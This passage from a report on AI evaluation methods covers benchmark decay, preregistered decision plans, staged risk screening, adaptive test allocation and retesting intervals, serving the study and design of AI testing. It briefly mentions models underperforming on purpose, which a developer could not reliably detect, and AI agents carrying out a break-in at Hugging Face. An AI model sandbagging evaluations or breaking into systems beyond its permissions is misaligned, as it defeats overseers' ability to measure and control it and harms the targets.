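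Schools have the same problem with coaching and leaked exam questions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that AI systems can pick up the style of a good answer without the substance. For example, a model's answers may include a warning that they could be wrong and still be badly overconfident.

A measure can stay useful after it becomes a target, so Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. After almost ten years of competition on ImageNet, models ranked in nearly the same order when tested on new photos. But language model developers choose their own training data, so they can more easily raise a score without a matching rise in ability. Decision-makers should therefore trust a score less when developers have both a strong reason to raise it and an easy way to do so.

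### Do benchmarks wear out?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark's validity as a resource that runs down and needs replacing. In their model:

score = true quality + bias + noise/B

B is the benchmark's validity, so a lower B means a noisier score. The closer an item's difficulty is to the ability of the best models, the more it adds to B. It adds less if developers have seen it or trained for it.

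Suppose a benchmark has 90 items that are now easy for the best models and add 0.02 each to B, and 10 hard items that add 1 each. B is then 11.8. If the hard items leak and lose half their value, B falls to 6.8 and the noise rises by 74%, compared with 8% if the easy items leak and lose half their value instead.

As models improve, testers need harder items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises at an increasing rate because few experts can do it. They argue that benchmark producers will spend too little on updates. Suppose an update costs £1 million and is worth £3 million to everyone who uses the scores. A producer who receives only a fifth of that benefit, or £600,000, won't pay for the update. This is a good case for public funding, provided that the benefit to users is that large.

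In the model, a benchmark loses validity because AI models improve and its questions become known. It will go out of date even if nobody runs it, but it could serve many users before then if its questions are kept secret. Heavy use still carries some risk, since running a test on a developer's servers gives the developer a chance to see the questions.

FrontierMath's hardest tier went from difficult to saturated in fourteen months, which fits the model well. Esposito and Zhang's own data are much less direct evidence. They come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, and cover over 1,000 professionals. The pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that the necessary experts are scarce, but it doesn't show how fast benchmarks lose validity. Esposito and Zhang list that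 rate as an open question, along with the value of an extra hard item and the share of the benefit that producers receive.

Replacement items may not always become more expensive, either. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, for example, doesn't require experts to work out the answers first. Items in the model also count only for how well they separate the best AI systems. An item far too hard for all of these systems adds almost nothing to B, but a release manager worried about weapons might find it most useful to learn that every system failed it.

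As a remedy, Esposito and Zhang propose keeping current questions secret while publishing who governs the benchmark, how experts write the questions, and how testers check for leaks. An independent body would run it, because a company with influence over a benchmark could favour subjects in which its own models do well. This seems sensible, but models can still become good enough to answer the questions even when secrecy prevents developers from training on them.

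### The case for open, repeatable scores

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that fixed scoring limits evaluators as well as developers. An evaluator who chooses her own question, experts and marking scheme can steer a study towards the answer she wants, perhaps without noticing. Ngo, though critical of evaluation research, shares this concern. He wants tests simple enough for onlookers to see that the designer couldn't have steered the result, because every arbitrary choice is another chance to steer it.

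Five choices with two options each allow 32 versions of a test. If each version independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, an evaluator could publish the worst result to alarm people, and a developer could publish the best to reassure them.

A public benchmark with a fixed scoring rule removes much of this freedom and lets other people check the result. METR's usual rule for handling cheating had a similar benefit when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because readers could see which of the three time horizons it would normally have reported.

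Even when scores are fixed, researchers can choose which benchmarks to report. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a single dominant benchmark favours methods that suit its quirks, but having several lets researchers pick those on which their models do best. A developer could avoid the second problem by naming its benchmarks before testing and publishing every result.

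Evaluators can do much the same for questions that are hard to score. Before a study of safeguards, for example, they could give an outside body the question, the rules for the attackers and the standard for success, and promise to publish whatever they find. This gives a one-off study some of the protection that a benchmark provides. Evaluators could still be biased in choosing the question, so someone else should have a say in the choice.

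Even under better rules, evaluators won't investigate hard-to-score questions if doing so loses them pay or promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests giving the people who investigate these questions fixed funding, with no bonus for papers or scores. Their other remedy is to separate the jobs. One team could run benchmarks and earn rewards for speed and accuracy, while another has a fixed budget for hard-to-score questions. Nobody would then be tempted to neglect those questions in favor of benchmarks. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and the second team's budget will need protection from cuts, since that team may have the least to show when money is short.

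## Methods for choosing which evaluations to run

A separate team with its own budget still has to decide which hard questions to investigate. It could estimate the value of information for every possible test, but someone has to think of the tests first, and a large developer may have hundreds of candidate tests. Evaluators can use several methods to list possible tests, shorten the list, and decide how often to repeat each test.

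| Method | What evaluators need | What they get | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing backwards | A decision and the person who makes it | An ability to test and a threshold | Only proposed, with worked examples |
| Screening in stages | A cheap test and a thorough one for each risk | A shorter list of risks to study in full | Practitioners recommend it, but there seems to be no trial on AI risks |
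| Adaptive allocation | A set of scenarios and a rating of how serious each failure would be | A choice of what to run next | One study that replayed recorded runs |
| Retesting interval | The cost of a test, the cost of being wrong and the speed of change | A date for the next test | A formula, and one estimate of how fast a real agent changed |

### Designing backwards from a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling four things before writing any test tasks. In its main example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. She worries that it could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure.

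1. **The decision.** The testers ask who will read the result and how they will use it. Here, a group of experts will analyse the results before anyone decides. The official cares only about the coming year and her own state.
2. **The threat.** The testers list who might do harm and how, then narrow this down to specific scenarios. The official is worried about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure. If her state has no nuclear plants, the testers can skip nuclear scenarios.
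3. **The critical capability.** The testers look for an ability that removes a bottleneck, handles the hardest part of an attack, or lets an attacker do much more of it. An insider can already program and knows the target, so help with those adds little. Moving from one computer to others on the network while still running malicious code is harder, so they test that.
4. **The threshold.** The model crosses it if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that enables this movement and does damage, such as wiping a server. The testers run the code against the security products that the state's infrastructure uses or will install within the year.

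A good threshold is fairly easy to measure and clearly connected to the threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues want any arguments about the threshold to happen during design, because they do much more damage once the results are in.

The threshold also helps testers decide how many runs they need. If the model fails 29 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that its success rate in that setting is below 10%. The 10% figure is only an example, and it may be too lenient if an insider could make many attempts before anyone noticed.

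Working backwards can save money by removing tasks that don't matter to the decision. Several groups have tested models on problems from CSAW, a hacking competition, but some are general puzzles such as finding a path through a maze. The decision also affects the scoring. Since the official fears insiders with AI help, she should count attempts that complete only some steps of an attack, because a person might manage the rest. If she feared a model acting alone, she would want to count only complete attacks.

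The method's main weakness is that a mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. If testers assume the attacker is an insider and the real attacker is an outsider, they will have left out the research on the target that an outsider needs to do. Gekker and colleagues admit that listing every threat in advance often isn't feasible, and recommend revising the list as the work goes on. They haven't tested whether their guidelines produce better evaluations.

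*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for organisations that want to use AI in their own work. Evaluators collect documents and interview the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by it. They turn the concerns they hear into things they can observe, then write a brief that lists the upcoming decisions and the evidence needed for them.

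In an example from Holmes and colleagues, a rail operator is considering an AI tool that ranks job applicants. The operator wants to know whether the tool would save staff time or create more work, and whether staff would rely on it too much. Evaluators could check whether the tool ranks similar applicants differently by looking only at its outputs, but they would have to watch people use it to learn whether busy staff simply interview the top few names. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure but don't test it, and for a small purchase the procedure's interviews might cost more than choosing the wrong tool.

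### Asking whether officials would act

The think tank RAND has a short check for research meant to influence policy. According to Wei, evaluators should ask whether demonstrating a capability would get officials' attention and whether officials could act on it. For biological weapons, officials might use the Biological Weapons Convention or export controls. If no existing power applies, evaluators can suggest a new one.

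An evaluator could apply this check by completing a sentence such as "If the model can do this, that office can use this power." If she can't name the office or the power, she should look for them before paying for the test, and she may find that she has the wrong audience. For example, an agency that regulates hospitals but not AI developers can't stop the release of a model that gives bad medical advice, though it may be able to restrict how hospitals use the model.

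This check may favor testing a capability other than the most worrying one. Wei accepts this, and it is reasonable for a team that wants its next report to have an effect. But if every team chose this way, nobody would study dangers that officials hadn't heard of yet. Officials' actions can also be hard to predict, as the White House's delay of GPT-5.6 showed. The check is practitioners' advice, and no one has published a comparison of tests chosen with and without it.

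### Writing down what each result would change

Before they start, evaluators can write down which decisions the results will inform and which results would trigger which actions, such as releasing a model, redesigning it or monitoring it more closely. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes this as one item in a long checklist for reporting evaluations, which is based on a review of 52 papers.

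The release manager from the opening case could do this for the attack on her model's filters:

| Result | What she will do |
|---|---|
| Someone gets past the filters within a day | Delay the release and repair the filters |
| Someone gets past them within a week | Release only to approved customers |
| Nobody gets past them in a week | Release to everyone |

Before running a test, the team can ask the decision-maker to write down what she would do after each possible result. This takes an hour or so and may save the cost of the test. If she would take the same action whatever the result, the team should do something else. The team should also press her for specifics, because an entry such as "consider further measures" leaves her free to do anything.

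A written plan doesn't guarantee that the manager will follow it, but it lets other people see when she hasn't. Few evaluators seem to publish such plans. Reuel and colleagues run a public platform that covers more than 5,800 models and 635 benchmarks. The platform has a field for linking to a preregistered plan, and they found that field empty for every benchmark. Most of the platform's data is collected automatically, so it may have missed some plans. It also lacks fields for some items on the checklist, so its records can't show how often evaluators link results to actions.

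### Screening in stages

There may be too many questions to study properly, even if evaluators consider only those relevant to decisions. Suppose a developer is worried about ten risk areas, such as hacking, fraud and biological weapons, and a full study of each costs $500,000. Studying all ten would cost $5 million.

The developer could first run a $5,000 screen in each area, such as a set of questions that a model would have to answer well before it could do much harm. If the screens rule out seven of the ten areas, the developer pays $50,000 for the screens and $1.5 million for full studies of the other three. The total of $1.55 million is $3.45 million less than full studies of all ten would cost.

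Missing a dangerous area can cost more than screening saves. Suppose exactly one of the ten areas is dangerous, a full study would certainly reveal it, and missing it would cost $50 million. Screening is then worthwhile only if its chance of missing the dangerous area is below 6.9%. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and screening is still the better choice. At 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the developer would do better to pay for all ten studies.

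The screens may also all fail for the same reason. If testers give the model too few tokens or a poor harness, it may look harmless in all ten areas. A model that underperforms on purpose might also look harmless, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra.

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, recommend a similar approach for testing changes to digital products. The paper came out of a roundtable of academics and data scientists from companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes a ladder of evidence in which simulations screen ideas, pilots and live experiments test the promising ones, and long-term comparisons measure lasting effects. Not every decision needs evidence from the top of the ladder. The group disagreed about whether simulated users could ever replace live experiments.

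A screen has to sort candidates reliably, but it doesn't have to measure anything precisely. To check a screen's reliability, Chou and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the ideas it rejected. The developer with ten risk areas could likewise run a full study of one or two areas that the screen had cleared.

These audits would reveal a very bad screen, but they are too expensive to show that a screen is good enough. Auditing 20 cleared areas over several releases would cost $10 million, and if all were found safe, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of cleared areas are dangerous. In the example, screening stops being worthwhile when about 1% of them are. Testing the screen on models that full studies have already found to be dangerous would cost less, though there may not be many of these models.

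A middle stage may be a better use of the money. Running a $50,000 test on each of the seven cleared areas would cost the developer another $350,000. If the first screen has a 10% chance of a miss and the test caught half of the dangers it missed, the expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. The developer would also have to pay for full studies after any false alarms.

Product teams can tolerate more screening mistakes than safety teams can, because wrongly rejecting an idea usually means only a missed improvement. A safety team that wrongly clears a risk may let people get hurt, so it should send doubtful cases on to a full study. With these figures, a full study is worth running whenever an area has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

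### Moving runs towards serious failures

Testers can also choose what to run next during a test. They can use the UK AI Security Institute's optstop to avoid further runs once an estimate is precise enough. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) instead shifts runs towards scenarios in which an agent is likely to fail and a failure would matter.

They tested the idea on 70 airline customer service scenarios. Each has a fixed impact score, which depends on what the agent is supposed to do:

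- 5 if the task involves an action that can't be undone
- 4 if it changes a booking or other record and involves a payment or confirmation
- 3 if it changes a record without either of these
- 1 if the agent only looks something up

The method then repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. For each scenario, draw a random failure rate from the range that is plausible given its results so far. The simplest version uses the distribution Beta(1 + failures, 1 + successes).
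2. Multiply this rate by the impact score, and run the scenario with the highest product.
3. Record whether the agent failed, and update that scenario's distribution.

Suppose a payment scenario with a score of 5 has failed once in four runs, and a lookup scenario with a score of 1 has failed three times in four. The average draws are 1/3 and 2/3, and multiplying them by the scores gives about 1.7 and 0.7. Most of the next runs will go to the payment scenario, although it fails less often. Because the draws are random, a scenario with few results will sometimes draw a high failure rate and be run again.

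A fuller version also predicts failure rates from features of the tasks, such as whether the customer wants to change a date. This helps at the start, when most scenarios have no results yet. The prediction counts as much as two real runs, so real results soon outweigh it.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared six strategies using 824 recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, replaying them 30 times in different orders. They added up the impact scores of the failures each strategy found, then compared that total with the highest total possible in the same number of runs. The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios, so runs of those scenarios added nothing to a strategy's total.

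| Strategy | Share of the maximum found in 50 runs | Budget spent on never-failing scenarios, 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs for every scenario | 24.9% | 34.2% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Random choice | 23.9% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 33.7% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 5.5% | 9.6% | 21.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 21.9% |
| Random draws × impact | 81.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
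| Random draws × impact, with task features | 86.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.4% |

With 50 runs, the fuller version found about three and a half times as much as equal allocation. But multiplying the failure rate so far by the impact score did nearly as well, and a team could do that in a spreadsheet. Random draws had a clearer advantage at 300 runs, where they found about 90% of the maximum, compared with 82.5% for the spreadsheet rule. By 700 runs, all the adaptive strategies had found nearly every recorded failure, and most of the remaining scenarios were harmless.

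The totals may overstate the method's usefulness because they count the tenth failure of one scenario as much as the first failure of another. In the fuller version, about 44 of the 50 runs ended in failure, so many probably repeated earlier failures. An engineer who already knows that a refund always goes wrong learns little from seeing it go wrong again, so testers could fix the totals by giving less credit for each repeat. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

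The results also can't serve as an overall failure rate. With equal allocation, about 22 of the 50 runs failed, so a buyer who took 44 out of 50 as the agent's normal failure rate would think it about twice as unreliable as it was. Buyers who want an overall rate need runs allocated equally or at random.

The low spending on scenarios that never failed is impressive, but those scenarios had only 6 to 17 recorded runs each. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 54% chance of passing 12 runs in a row. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs is unexamined, not verified safe. The impact scores are also fixed by hand, so the method will tend to avoid a dangerous scenario that someone has rated too low. So far the evidence covers one kind of task and one fairly old model.

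### Deciding when to test again

A good result becomes less reliable as a system and the people using it change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) works out how often a company should retest an agent in use. It proves that testing has no value if repairs can't respond to the results. If a company has no engineers to fix the agent, or set its repair schedule in advance, testing doesn't change its expected losses, and it still pays for the tests. For a release manager, restricting or withdrawing a model would also count as a repair.

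The value of a test also depends on how many repairs the company can make. In one of their examples, an agent has two suspect parts. One is causing a loss of 10 and the other is fine, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A repair costs 1.

| Repairs the company can make | Net gain without a test | Net gain with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
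| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

If the test costs 2, only the company that can make one repair should buy it. The company that can make two would do better to fix both parts without testing.

To choose an interval, a company needs three figures. One is the cost of a batch of tests, *c*. Another is *q*, the drift, or how much the variance of the company's estimate grows each week as the agent changes. The third is *k*, the weekly loss from each unit of that variance. If the company tests every *h* weeks and sampling noise is small, its average weekly cost is:

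*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2

The first part is the cost of testing and the second is the average cost of acting on old information. There is also a small cost from sampling noise, which hardly depends on *h* when batches are large. The total is lowest at:

*h*\* = √(2*c*/(*kq*))

With *c* = $2,000, *k* = $10,000 and *q* = 0.1 per week, the best interval is two weeks. The company spends $1,000 a week on testing and loses $1,000 a week by acting on old information. Testing every week or every four weeks would raise the combined total to $2,500 a week. A rough estimate of drift is therefore often good enough. A company that overestimated *q* by a factor of four would test weekly and pay 25% more than necessary. If batches are small and noisy, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

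Zhang and Esposito estimated drift for an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist with nine groups of items such as delays, interruptions and sound quality.

Zhang and Esposito first had to separate changes in the agent from changes in the reviewers. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter one joined, whose scores on the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average barely improved over the whole period, but after adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.53 standard deviations. They could make this adjustment because the first reviewer had scored part of every batch. Companies that use AI models as judges need a similar overlap whenever they change the judge.

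The agent's reliability changed even when the company hadn't recorded a new release. At the estimated rate of change, an evaluation result would stay useful for about five weeks (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks). After that, the company could no longer tell whether reliability had changed by as much as it had around the agent's biggest update.

Zhang and Esposito didn't calculate the best interval because they didn't know the cost of a batch or the losses from unreliability. With the invented costs above and their estimate of drift, the formula gives an interval of about seven weeks, with a range of about three and a half to fifteen. But the formula assumes gradual drift, and most of the agent's improvement came in a few jumps, including one in late May that nobody has explained. For an agent like this, it would make sense to retest after every known change and run small regular batches to catch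 jumps with no known cause.

The data can't show whether testing improved the agent, because every part of the agent was tested and there is no untested part to compare. Findings arrived about every two weeks, but the company released only three updates in five months that affected the agent's behaviour, and none of the recorded code changes mentions a finding. Some of the improvement might reflect a change in the applicants.

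Support requests are some evidence that the agent did improve. Requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems, although people don't report every failure. By September there were about 428 fewer interview-related requests a month than there would have been if the ratio between the two had stayed at its May level. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, so if each request costs the company $100, the testing would pay for itself if it caused 18% of that reduction. The 18% figure depends heavily on which months Zhang and Esposito chose to compare, and it leaves out the engineers' time.

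### Keeping some money for open exploration

The interviewing agent also had a problem that its checklist missed. Reviewers scored a version the company hadn't yet released on nine checklist items and gave each interview an overall mark out of 10. The average overall mark fell from 8.5 in spring 2026 to 3.9 by early summer, while the checklist scores hardly moved. Zhang and Esposito take this as a reason to keep a question about overall impression on a technical form. Nearly all the marks came from one reviewer, so this is only a single example, but the extra question took almost no effort.

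Every method in this section finds only the problems someone thought to ask about. If nobody lists a threat, testers won't screen for it or design a test for it. Adaptive methods select from existing scenarios, and retesting repeats the old questions.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a company tests a coding agent on routine debugging in a two-week trial, but customers then use it to move whole programs to a new system. Analysts could give more weight to any such moves in the trial, but if there were none, no amount of debugging data would show how well the agent does them. Similarly, OpenAI built a test for behaviour like the break-in at Hugging Face only after its agents had carried out that break-in.

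There is a good case for reserving part of the budget for work without a fixed question. Skilled people could use the model for a few weeks and report anything odd, read a random sample of its records, or play the part of a misbehaving model, as a METR researcher did at Anthropic.

Nobody seems to have worked out how large the reserve should be. In the screening example, 10% of the $1.55 million would be $155,000, which could pay for 31 more screens in areas outside the original list, or for several people to spend a few weeks exploring. Some of the strategies that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared also choose at random 10% of the time, but only among the 70 known scenarios, so their results don't support any particular size for the reserve.

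Open exploration can also mislead. Someone who tries 200 strange requests will probably get at least one alarming answer, so the team should treat each discovery as a lead. If a lead looks serious, the team can write down what would confirm it and what the decision-maker would then do, before running a planned test. An urgent danger may justify a temporary restriction while the team checks.

After a year, the team can count how many of these leads resulted in a new test, a repair or a different decision. If several did, and the planned tests would have missed them, the team should probably enlarge the reserve. If none did, the team could first change who does the exploring, since the same few people may keep missing the same things.
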